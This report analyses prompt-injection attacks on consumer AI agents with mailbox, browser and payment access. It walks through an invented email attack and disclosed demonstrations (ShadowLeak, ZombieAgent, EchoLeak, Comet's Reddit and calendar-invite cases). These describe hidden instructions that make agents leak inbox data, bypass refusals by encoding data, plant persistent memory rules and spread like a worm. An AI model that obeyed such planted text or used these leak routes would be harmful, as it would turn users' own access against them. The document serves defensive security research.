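# Security failures of consumer AI agents with payment and email access

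## What a personal agent holds and how an outsider reaches it

A personal agent is software that uses a language model to act for one user in that user's accounts, files and apps. It can open an airline's site, pick a flight and pay for it, whereas a chatbot would only answer a question about flights. Examples include Meta's Muse and Manus; OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers; ChatGPT, once a user has connected apps to it; and web browsers with a built-in agent. National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* describes how such software commonly breaks a request into steps, carries them out with outside tools and apps, and in some products keeps working in the background.

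*AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) reports that people who do not write software for a living began letting AI agents manage their calendars, read and write their files and control their browsers at the beginning of 2026. They used OpenClaw and agents first built for programmers, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Axios reporter, who has covered cybersecurity for years and was wary of these agents, now uses them to fill out expense reports, triage email and book haircuts.

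A personal agent needs access to the user's accounts and data to do its work. For example, it has to read the user's mail to triage it. An outsider who compromises the agent may be able to use any access the user has given it.

It is hard to establish how many people have given agents access to their accounts and data. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 consumer report in which 36% had given agents access to their email, 33% to their browsers, 31% to messaging apps, 29% to cloud storage, 27% to calendars, 23% to health apps and 20% to financial accounts. The report is by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in the answer. The web page that carries its enterprise survey, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), also congratulates Anthropic on its stock market flotation "from your partners". The quoted passage doesn't give a base for the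 percentages, so they could refer to all consumers or only to people who already use agents.

If other surveys are roughly right, the second reading is more likely. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Channel V Media surveyed 7,675 people and found that only 8% of US adults use agentic AI. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,026 US adults in October 2026 and found that 68% used an agent at least weekly. The gap is so wide that the two firms were probably counting different things as agents. SEON's respondents were more cautious about money. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, and 15% would share financial information with one, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* found that 16% were interested in letting AI manage their money directly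 in July to September 2026, down from 20% in the autumn of 2025, even as more consumers connected assistants to their bank and card accounts. People are apparently much more willing to let an agent see their balance than to let it move their money.

### The inventory

Of a personal agent's permissions, email access exposes the user most widely. Nylas, a company whose software connects programs to mailboxes, offers agents full read and write access to a user's existing inbox, and the agent's messages go out from the user's own address (*Share your email with your agent*). A thief with the same access could read years of correspondence and write to the user's bank, employer or parents under the user's name.

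The thief could also get into other accounts, because most websites treat control of an inbox as proof of identity. When someone reports a forgotten password, the site emails a link to the address on file, and whoever opens that link chooses the new password. An attacker can request a reset at any shop or bank where the victim has an account, using old receipts in the mailbox to find them, and then needs only to open the email. For this reason, Rishi Bhargava, interviewed in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, puts email first among the things to withhold from an agent. He co-founded Descope, which sells identity security, so he has a product to promote, but password resets do work this way. He doesn't mention that a reset email alone won't get an attacker into an account that also requires a code from the user's phone. However, many accounts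 don't require such a code, and some send it to the same inbox.

An agent on the user's own computer may be able to open every file the user can, which on many machines includes tax returns, passport scans and a document full of passwords. Tech Brew's *The AI agent craze is molting into a security nightmare* points out that because such an agent runs all the time, attackers have much more time to attack it than a single chat session would give them. Some products limit access more tightly, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which Tech Brew says runs each task as a separate session and reaches only the folders the user grants for that task.

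A browser session is less visible to the user than a file and often more useful to an attacker. After a user logs in, the website stores a short string, called a session cookie, in the browser and treats later requests that include it as coming from the user. An agent in that browser can therefore act as the user without a password, and so can an attacker who steers the agent. The attacker doesn't need the second login code either, because the user has already entered it. Bhargava complains that agents go through login flows designed for humans, often without the site detecting them.

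Outside the browser, agents reach services through connectors, which let the agent read or act in a service such as Gmail. When a user sets up a connector, the service asks for approval and issues a token, a string that proves the login. Anyone who holds the token can act as the user from any computer, without the password, until the token expires or the user revokes it. The possible harm depends on the token's permissions. For example, a token that only allows reading a calendar can't be used to send mail. API keys are similar strings that programs use to call paid services, including the language model itself. A thief could use a key to run up charges or read any data it gives access to, and many keys stay valid until someone cancels them.

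Some users also give the agent plain passwords. Bhargava objects to this even when the passwords are kept in a vault, if the agent then works in the account without restriction. A credential store keeps passwords and tokens separate from the agent and uses them on its behalf without letting it read them. This prevents copying but does less to prevent misuse, because the agent can still log in.

Payment cards raise the same two problems. A thief who has the number, expiry date and security code can buy things at many online shops, which is why some payment systems issue single-use card numbers. But an attacker who controls what the agent buys doesn't need to see the number.

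Personal agents also keep notes about their users from one task to the next, and these can give a fair picture of a person's health, family and habits. Tech Brew adds that harm done through a stored memory may continue after its cause is removed. Its larger concern is that passwords, keys, tokens and permissions once scattered across a person's devices and accounts are now in one place.

### One stream of text

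A language model produces text by repeatedly computing which word fragment should come next in a sequence. (These fragments are also called tokens, but they are unrelated to login tokens.) A surrounding program turns the model into an agent. The program combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into one long sequence. When the model's output is a tool call, such as a mailbox search, the program runs the search, appends the results to the sequence and runs the model again.

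An email that an agent opens enters the same sequence of text as the user's request. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than a retrieved document. This helps, but training only gives the model a tendency to follow the markers. No mechanism enforces them the way an operating system stops one program from reading another's memory.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text in an email, web page or file, and the agent treats it as an instruction although its user did not write it. Language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and Simon Willison (2025) traces the problem to this ability in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The models cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following.

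Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types pieces of a database command into a web form and the website pastes them into its own command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. This does not work for prompt injection, because a model has to interpret the words of an email to summarise them.

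He also complains that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into saying something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, so developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, even though its victim is the user.

Models often ignore a second prompt inside an email, and some agents, such as Manus, warn the user about it, so TechRadar's claim that an AI would simply execute both prompts is too strong. Willison claims that there is "a very good chance" the model will obey, and that the same text can fail on one run and succeed on the next. This is also why he is impatient with vendors whose filters catch 95% of attacks. Suppose a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and sending twenty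 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance will be higher if the attacker learns from failures and may be lower if they send the same text twenty times.

### One email, followed through

The following case is invented. Anna has connected her mailbox to a personal agent and allowed it to read, search and send.

1. A stranger sends Anna an email that looks like a delivery notice. Further down, a passage addressed to any assistant handling the mailbox asks it to collect recent password-reset messages and pass them to an outside address. The spam filter finds no malware and no suspicious link, and delivers the message.
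2. The next morning Anna asks her agent what is new. She does nothing else in this story.
3. The agent calls the mail service through its connector. The service checks the token, which is valid, and returns the new messages, including the stranger's.
4. The program appends all of them to the model's sequence, below Anna's request. From here on the stranger's passage and Anna's question are text of the same kind.
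5. The model's next output is a search for password-reset messages. Anna has allowed searching, so the program runs it and appends the results.
6. The model's next output is an email to the outside address containing those results. Anna has allowed sending too. The mail service sends it from her account, and the data has left.
7. The agent writes the summary that Anna asked for. It may or may not mention the delivery notice.

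If the stranger asked a shop to reset Anna's password shortly before she sat down, and the reset link has not expired, the stranger can now choose a new password.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only used the agent as usual. Nobody broke into the mail service or guessed a password, and every permission check passed. The failure came between steps 4 and 5, when the agent began using Anna's access to follow a stranger's instructions and nothing in the setup could detect it. The attack would have failed if the model had ignored the passage, if the connector had lacked permission to send mail, or if the program had asked Anna before sending to an unknown address and she had read the question.

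### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this kind of failure its name. It tells a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

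Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and its own permission over the directory, and having "no way to keep them apart". This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program that holds authority from one party and uses it, at another's prompting, for something the first never intended. Anna's agent is also a confused deputy, but its position is worse because the stranger who wrote to her had no rights in her mailbox beyond the ability to put a message in it, whereas the Tymshare user was a customer entitled to run the compiler.

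Hardy explains why the problem was hard to fix. Tymshare could have made the compiler refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. Refusing every file in SYSX would have blocked some users who had a legitimate reason to write there. The engineers added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. New exceptions to the rules opened holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke programs that had worked. When Hardy last wrote the rules down, the condition for opening a file contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

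He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, the user would pass it another for the debugging output, and a file name alone would not open anything. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, recommends the same remedy for AI agents. Bhargava similarly wants agents to have their own identities, with only the permissions a task needs. For a morning summary, Anna's agent would get a reference for reading new messages but none for sending them.

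This would have stopped the attack on Anna, but it works less well when a task needs both powers. If she asks the agent to answer her mail, it must read what strangers write and also send messages, and the strangers' text can influence the model that chooses what to send. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, was fixed code, which would write statistics to one place and debugging output to another no matter what a user typed.

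### The lethal trifecta

Willison's June 2025 essay gives users a rule of thumb that an agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Exposure to untrusted content means any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can trick an agent that has all three features into fetching private data and sending it out.

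Anna's mailbox supplied all three by itself. In other cases, the combination comes from several tools that each look harmless alone. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging outside tools into a language model, because it encourages users to mix tools from different makers. One tool may read private files and another fetch web pages, and neither maker can see that a user has combined them.

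An agent without permission to send mail may still have the third feature, an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which data can leave. A tool that can load an image from a web address can carry data out in the request for the image, and Willison counts even a link that the user might click as such a channel.

He listed seventeen working products and services in which researchers had reported this class of attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot a few weeks before he wrote. These repeated reports are evidence that the weakness was common, but they give little indication of how many users lost data through it. Vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but the model was still as likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text.

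The trifecta is a test for data theft and misses other harms. For example, a malicious web page can make an agent delete files or order the wrong goods without leaking any private data. Hardy's older concept of the confused deputy covers these cases better because it concerns the misuse of authority in general.

### Ways in and what follows

Attackers can reach an agent through the text it reads, which is a new route, or through ordinary software bugs. The agent's app may leave a token in a file that any other program on the computer can open, or the vendor's server may fail to check that a request comes from the account's owner. Attacks that exploit such bugs bypass the model, so training it better would not prevent them. Programmers can usually fix these bugs completely, but no one can promise the same for prompt injection.

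The remaining route is through malicious add-ons. Many agents let users install extensions that teach them new tasks. Tech Brew reports that a security researcher published a fake extension, called a "skill", for Moltbot (OpenClaw's name at the time), and that thousands of people downloaded it within days, giving it access to files, programs and login credentials. This was a demonstration, but the people who installed the skill were real users who did not know that. They misjudged a stranger's software, which is an old problem, but here the host program already had access to their mail and files.

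An attack can combine these routes. A skill may contain written instructions for the model as well as code, and a prompt injection may simply trigger a bug that the attacker could not otherwise reach.

What the attacker gains is a separate matter from how the attacker got in, and the damage takes three forms:

- Credential capture: the attacker obtains a password, token, key or card number that the agent holds or can reach. The attacker can then work from another machine, and switching the agent off does not help. The user has to revoke the token, change the password or cancel the card.
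- Remote control: the attacker makes the agent, or the machine it runs on, carry out the attacker's actions. No secret has to leave. The agent itself sends the mail, places the order or deletes the files, and the services involved see the user's normal login.
- Data leakage: private data leaves the user's control through something the agent does. Revoking access afterwards prevents further loss and does nothing about the copies already made.

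Any of the entry routes can lead to any of these outcomes, and one outcome often leads to another. In Anna's case, the stranger first had remote control for two tool calls. The forwarded messages were data leakage, and the stranger's use of a reset link in them to set a new password at the shop was credential capture.

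## Emails that made ChatGPT leak the inbox, June 2025 to January 2026

In June 2025, researchers at Radware, a network and application security company, demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT very similar to the one in Anna's invented case. In the attack, which they called ShadowLeak, they hid instructions in an email, and ChatGPT sent personal data from the mailbox to a server they controlled. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and in September Radware reported a second group of demonstration attacks, ZombieAgent, which got around the fix and could also leave lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

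Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, had already shown the same weakness. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the firm Aim Security found in January 2025 that one email could make Copilot put internal data into the web address of an image. The employee's Outlook or Teams window would then load the image from the attacker's server, sending the data with the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

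### One email and a research request

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The user sets a topic, and the agent spends five to thirty minutes reading websites and documents before it writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services. Radware's technical account, *ShadowLeak*, assumes the user has turned on both Gmail and web search. With both on, the agent can read private mail, receives text from strangers, and can contact outside servers, so it meets all three of Willison's conditions.

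The attacker's email looked like an office message about a restructuring. Email formatting can hide text from a human reader, for example by making it white on a white background, but the model still receives the words. In the hidden text, the attacker told the agent to find an employee's full name and home address elsewhere in the inbox, then open a web page with both in its URL. The attacker described the page as a public employee directory used for compliance checks.

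Requesting such a page sends data out just as requesting an image does. Servers commonly record the URLs requested from them, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), so whoever runs the server can read the name and street in the URL even if the page is blank.

Radware's test user then asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new-employee process. The agent read a genuine message from the personnel department, read the attacker's message, and opened the web address with the name and street in it. It did not ask the user first, and nothing on the screen showed the request.

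At first the agent refused to send personal data to an outside address, even when the email claimed that the user had asked for the transfer. In some attempts it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers made progress when they stopped working only on getting the model to comply and also looked at the tools it could call. Some requests then went through, but without the data. In the final version, the model encoded the data before making the request. Radware thinks this worked because a later check received only a harmless-looking string. This is an inference, since the researchers could not inspect OpenAI's software, but it fits the sequence of failures. OpenAI had apparently put one defence in the model's training and another in the tool that opened pages, and the attack had to defeat both.

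Radware claims the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests with the final version of the email, but doesn't give the number of runs. Its customer advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), puts the success rate at roughly half for a simple instruction and a plain web address, and higher when the email sounded urgent and official. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints most of one of the elaborate emails and gives a success rate of 50% in testing. The two companies' figures may differ because they tested different versions of the email or of ChatGPT.

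### Why the user's security software saw nothing

When ChatGPT uses the Gmail connector, OpenAI's servers fetch the messages from Google's. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers also opened the attacker's page, so the stolen data travelled from Google to OpenAI and then to the attacker. The user's computer only sent the question and displayed the finished report. Radware calls this theft from the service's own machines "server-side exfiltration".

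Antivirus software on a laptop monitors that laptop's programs and connections, and a company firewall monitors traffic that crosses the company's network. ShadowLeak produced no activity that either could inspect. But in EchoLeak, the request for the image started on the employee's side, where a strict rule about permitted sites could have blocked it.

Server-side exfiltration also gave the attacker more choice of where to send the data. Since December 2023, OpenAI had restricted which images ChatGPT could load, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who wrote the post, had reported the image leak to OpenAI early in 2023. Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research opened by itself, although it also described requests to suspicious addresses that failed. Some check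 evidently existed, but it was not a fixed list of permitted sites.

Radware exaggerates in its advisory when it calls the flaw "impossible to prevent", since a user could have disconnected Gmail or left web search off. Radware is right that training people not to click on suspicious links would not have helped, because nobody had to click, and that an affected company would find no trace in its own network records. But the attacker's email would still be in the inbox, and OpenAI could record what its servers requested. Radware recommends stripping hidden text from emails before an agent reads them and, as the stronger measure, using software that compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for. On the same web page, it was recruiting customers for a trial of its own agent protection product.

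The attack reached only the data of the person who received the email, unlike the cross-account flaw in ChatGPT of 2026.

### When OpenAI fixed it

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that passes researchers' findings to software makers. Bugcrowd forwarded the report to OpenAI the next day, and Radware added a more reliable variant of the attack. Radware says OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling it. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

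Press reports don't clearly separate the date OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw from the date it announced the fix. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI "told Radware it fixed the flaw on September 3", which could mean it made the repair that day or only announced it. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that OpenAI declared the flaw fixed by early August, although Radware says it heard nothing then. The simplest reading is that OpenAI changed the software in early August and confirmed it on 3 September. Radware doesn't explain how it knows the August date, but presumably its test email stopped working.

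On that reading, the hole stayed open for about seven weeks after the report, and for an unknown period before it. Radware published its findings on 18 September, after the attack had stopped working.

### The second way out

Eight days later, on 26 September, Radware reported ZombieAgent to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, showing that it could again make ChatGPT leak data from a connected mailbox. As before, an attacker sent an email, the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and ChatGPT followed the instructions in the email. The data again left from OpenAI's servers, but by a different method.

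Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had responded to the earlier attacks by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. ChatGPT could still open an address as it found it, but could no longer add data such as a name or street to the end, which was the route ShadowLeak had used. However, the agent could still choose which addresses to open. If an attacker supplies several ready-made addresses and the agent chooses among them based on what is in the mailbox, the server's records reveal something about the mailbox even though every address is unaltered.

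The rule against altering addresses slowed leaking but did not prevent it. Choosing one of *n* addresses can convey at most log₂ *n* bits, which is one bit for two addresses and about ten for a thousand. One bit can tell a stranger whether an inbox contains mail from a cancer clinic, and a series of choices can spell out whole words. Radware again claimed a success rate of 100%.

Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September and forwarded it to OpenAI. It contacted OpenAI again on 28 October, after Radware asked for an update. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published on 8 January 2026. During those 81 days, OpenAI was extending connectors, the feature that the attack relied on. In December it moved them from beta to general availability, and it now calls them apps, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows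 for silent account takeover*. TechRadar also notes that Radware gave a date for the fix but did not explain how the fix worked.

OpenAI's post of 28 January 2026 describes a stricter rule that may be part of the answer, although the post doesn't mention ZombieAgent. An agent may open an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already collected that exact address. Otherwise, the agent has to look for a different site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue. The crawler collects public web addresses as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations, so it will not have collected an address that contains Anna's street or a batch of addresses that an attacker made up that morning.

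Rehberger calls the rule a significant improvement but still expects small leaks. An attacker who runs a large website may already have enough indexed pages to choose among, and he says OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its own paper. He suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, but had not tested whether OpenAI already does so. He also worries that some OpenAI developers won't apply the rule in their products. The 2023 restriction on images was at first missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

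By March 2026, OpenAI said the protection, which it calls Safe Url, covered both searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may still follow instructions in a stranger's email, a limit common to many patches against prompt injection. It claims only that the agent should not quietly leak a user's data through a web address.

### Instructions that stay in memory

ShadowLeak ended with the research task, but ZombieAgent could last longer because ChatGPT's memory feature, on by default, stores facts about the user and brings them into later conversations. If an attacker gets an instruction into that memory, the attack continues without a new break-in, which security researchers call persistence.

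OpenAI had already blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a conversation where it had used a connector, so it could not save a malicious email's contents directly to memory. OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses that it found in memory. But Radware discovered that the first rule did not stop ChatGPT from reading its memory first and then using a connector.

When the user shared the researchers' file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saved two rules from it to memory. The first was to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote anything, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The ban on opening web addresses from memory didn't apply, because the address was in the email. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each question, even in a new conversation.

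This design probably also let the attacker change the task later by sending another email with the same subject line, although Radware doesn't report trying that. Closing the conversation did not remove the stored rules, so the user would have had to find and delete them.

Radware's press material makes the memory attack sound easier than it was. Reading the email required no click, but the attack was not zero-click, because the user had to share the attacker's file once to plant the rules. That is not hard to achieve, since people often give ChatGPT documents from strangers. Some headlines also used "account takeover" loosely, as the attacker never obtained a password or token for ChatGPT. In the terms used above, this was remote control of the agent, followed by data leakage.

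Attackers can also plant such instructions without a file. Pascal Geenens, head of threat intelligence at Radware, told Security Boulevard that criminals could easily do so after logging in to an account with stolen details (*Radware Discloses ZombieAgent Technique to Compromise AI Agents*, 2026). Changing the password would lock the thief out, but a rule saved in memory would presumably remain.

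Lasting instructions can do harm even when no data leaks. Radware also altered the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, and ChatGPT then gave misleading medical advice. Users could check ChatGPT's list of memories, but few would think to compare it with their medical records.

Other agents with memory have the same problem. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack in two phases. First, the user asks the agent an ordinary question about a text, image or PDF, and the agent stores a rule unrelated to the question. Later, when the user asks for a new calendar event, the rule makes the agent add the attacker's account as an attendee, and the invitation reveals the private details. The attack doesn't involve a web page, so a check on web addresses like the one OpenAI built would not catch it.

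### From one inbox to the next

In Radware's remaining demonstration, the malicious email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect email addresses from the inbox and leak them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. Radware compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

Radware's documents differ on who sends the new messages. According to its advisory, *ZombieAgent* (2026), the compromised agent may send them itself, but according to its technical report, the attacker's server sends them. If a message came from Anna's account, it would come from someone the recipients know. A message from the attacker's server is easier for a spam filter to reject, and shutting down that server would stop the spread.

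Such an attack grows only while each victim leads to more than one new victim on average. If each inbox yields *k* new addresses and a fraction *p* of those recipients become victims, that average is *kp*. With fifty new addresses per inbox, *p* would have to exceed 2%. A recipient becomes a victim only if the message gets past the spam filter, their mailbox is connected to ChatGPT, and they ask ChatGPT to read their mail while the flaw is still open. In a company that has connected ChatGPT to everyone's mail, 2% seems quite reachable, although colleagues' inboxes contain many of the same addresses, which lowers *k* after the first few rounds. Reaching 2% among private users in 2025 is much less certain. Radware demonstrated the mechanism but published no measurement of how far the attack would spread.

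### Did anyone lose data?

Insurance Journal reports that the Radware researchers who found ShadowLeak sent the email to themselves and had no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw. A Radware spokesperson told The Record the same. Knutsson opens a Fox News article by saying that hackers "briefly weaponized" Deep Research and stole Gmail data. That claim looks like a misreading, because the article names no victim or attacker and goes on to describe Radware's demonstration.

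The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and summarises it by machine. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), one of its entries, states that OpenAI patched the flaw in December but "incidents of data theft had already occurred", and classes the harm as realised. A label marks the text as AI generated, and a notice warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. The monitor's entry on the earlier flaw, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), states only that ShadowLeak "could have" led to harm.

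Radware's technical report on ZombieAgent describes demonstrations and the exchange with Bugcrowd and OpenAI, but no theft from a real user. Security Boulevard reported in the week of the disclosure that Radware had not yet seen this type of attack in the wild.

One sentence from the company does suggest real attacks. In its press release of 8 January, Radware (2026) quotes Geenens on a "dangerous blind spot that attackers are already exploiting". The blind spot is companies' general inability to see what their agents do, not ZombieAgent specifically. The release's legal notice also lists the sentence among the company's forward-looking statements, which it defines as statements about future events that may turn out differently, so Radware can hardly have meant it as a report of known thefts. The summary on the OECD's site may have come from this sentence, or from news articles that described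 the demonstration as a real attack. Either way, the summary is not good evidence that anyone lost data.

Radware saw no attack, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, because the company says these attacks leave nothing for outsiders to see. OpenAI would be better placed to know, since its servers made the requests. In a statement to The Record, OpenAI confirmed that the ShadowLeak report had come through its bug bounty programme but did not address whether anyone had used the flaw. When OpenAI wrote about "real-world" prompt injection attacks in March 2026, the one email it reprinted as an example was Radware's, and it said that most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

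## Browser agents inside logged-in accounts, August 2025 to August 2026

ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent worked through connectors, so they could reach only the services the user had linked to ChatGPT. A browser agent usually isn't limited this way. It reads pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, and it can open any site where the user is logged in. Perplexity, an AI search company, built its agent into its own browser, Comet, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Atlas. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, also known as Claude for Chrome, is an extension for Google's browser. Google added Gemini to Chrome, and Microsoft added Copilot to Edge.

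Many people have at least tried these products. According to aicentral's *open sesame*, Claude in Chrome has passed seven million downloads and Samsung ships Comet on its Galaxy S26 phones. Neither fact shows how many people let the agent act in their accounts.

### What the same-origin policy does

A browser may have a bank open in one tab and a stranger's site in another. Both sites send scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read another page only if that page has the same origin as its own, meaning the same protocol (such as https), host name and port number in its address. The stranger's script therefore can't read the bank balance.

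The same-origin policy limits what a page can read from other origins more than what it can send to them. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker's page makes the browser send the bank a request, such as a payment order, and the browser may attach the bank's session cookie. Banks defend against this by putting a secret value in each form and rejecting any request without it. The attacker's page can't supply the value because the policy stops it from reading the form. In cross-site scripting, the attacker gets a script into the bank's page. The script has the bank's origin, so the policy doesn't restrict it.

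These protections have never applied to the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent can do the same. After reading the stranger's page, it can open the bank's page, read the balance and type it into a form on the stranger's site. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read across origins. The secret value doesn't help either, because the agent fills in the bank's real form, which already contains it. A stranger who once had to persuade the user to do this may now only need to place text where the agent will read it.

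Several groups have independently confirmed the problem. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several agentic browsers, including leaks of data from one site to another, and compares them to cross-site scripting and request forgery. A University of Washington team studied seven agentic browsers and found that four opened ways around the same-origin policy. The team demonstrated an attack only on Atlas, where one website stole information from another when both appeared on the same page, as if an advertisement could read the email next to it. It found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet.

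*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, by Google's security staff (Parker, 2025), calls prompt injection from outside content the main new threat to all agentic browsers, and notes that it can come from user reviews as well as malicious sites. Users therefore can't protect themselves just by avoiding disreputable websites.

### A comment on Reddit

Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing an agent for it, published the first of the Comet findings on 20 August 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib explain that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, Comet passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request.

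In their demonstration, the user opened a Reddit discussion in which a comment contained hidden instructions, and clicked the button for a summary. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then asked Perplexity for a one-time login code, opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone reading the discussion could then log in to the user's Perplexity account.

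The attacker needed no server because the attack arrived through Reddit and the stolen data left the same way. OpenAI's later check on web addresses would probably not have stopped this attack, since the agent sent the data by posting a comment on a well-known site. The login code gave no protection because the agent could open the mailbox it was sent to.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity had a first fix two days later, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. The flaw appeared to be closed on 13 August, but after publication Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully fixed it, and reported it again. For the attack to work, the user had to open the page and ask for a summary. Brave's report describes a demonstration and names no victim.

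Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping page text separate from the user's request, checking each proposed action against that request, and asking the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email. They also recommend separating agent browsing from ordinary browsing, since an agent summarising a Reddit discussion doesn't need to open Gmail. Unlike the other three measures, this one doesn't depend on judging any text or action correctly. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas.

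### A hidden interface in Comet

Browsers normally prevent websites and extensions from running programs on the computer. In November 2025, SquareX, a browser security company, reported that Perplexity's Comet browser had an interface that allowed this. The interface was based on the Model Context Protocol, and SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity's Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025) reports that Perplexity had documented the interface only sparsely.

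SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* explains that Comet came with two built-in extensions that users could not disable, one for analytics and one that carried out the agent's actions. SquareX made a malicious extension that impersonated the analytics one. It passed a command through a Perplexity web page to the agent's extension, which used Comet's MCP API to run ransomware, which locks a user's files and demands payment. The attack gave remote control of the whole machine without prompt injection. A better-trained model would not have prevented it, because the flaw was that the agent's extension accepted a command from the fake extension.

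The malicious extension had to be on the computer first. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, Perplexity called the claims "entirely false" because someone would have to turn on developer mode and install the extension by hand. It also argued that users must agree to install local tools and confirm the commands these tools run. SquareX conceded to SecurityWeek that its demonstration required user interaction, but said it wanted to show how much the interface allowed. An attacker who compromised Perplexity's software supply chain would not need the user to install anything.

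SquareX had found a real loss of protection, because in an ordinary browser the extension could not have started programs on the computer. Perplexity is right, though, that few users would follow those steps, and a person who installs a stranger's extension by hand is at risk in any browser.

The two companies also disagree about what happened after the report. SquareX notified Perplexity on 4 November, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*. Perplexity said it could not open the report and got no answer when it asked for access. SquareX said that Perplexity silently updated Comet after seeing the demonstration, and that outside researchers had reproduced the attack before the update. A silent update would seem inconsistent with "entirely false", but the claim comes only from SquareX. Perplexity said it knew of no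 attacks on Comet users.

### A meeting invitation and the files on the disk

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, had meanwhile found a way to steal files through Comet without installing anything. A browser can display files on the user's disk as well as websites. This is harmless in an ordinary browser, because only the user can open those files, but Comet's agent could open them too.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that began with a calendar invitation. The top of the invitation looked like a normal job interview, and instructions for the agent were far below, where few people would scroll. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it followed the instructions to the researchers' website, where further instructions led it to search the user's folders and open a file of passwords. Comet then added the file's contents to a web address and opened that address,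 as ChatGPT had done in ShadowLeak. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user after the data had been sent, but it gave no warning in another version that ran in the background.

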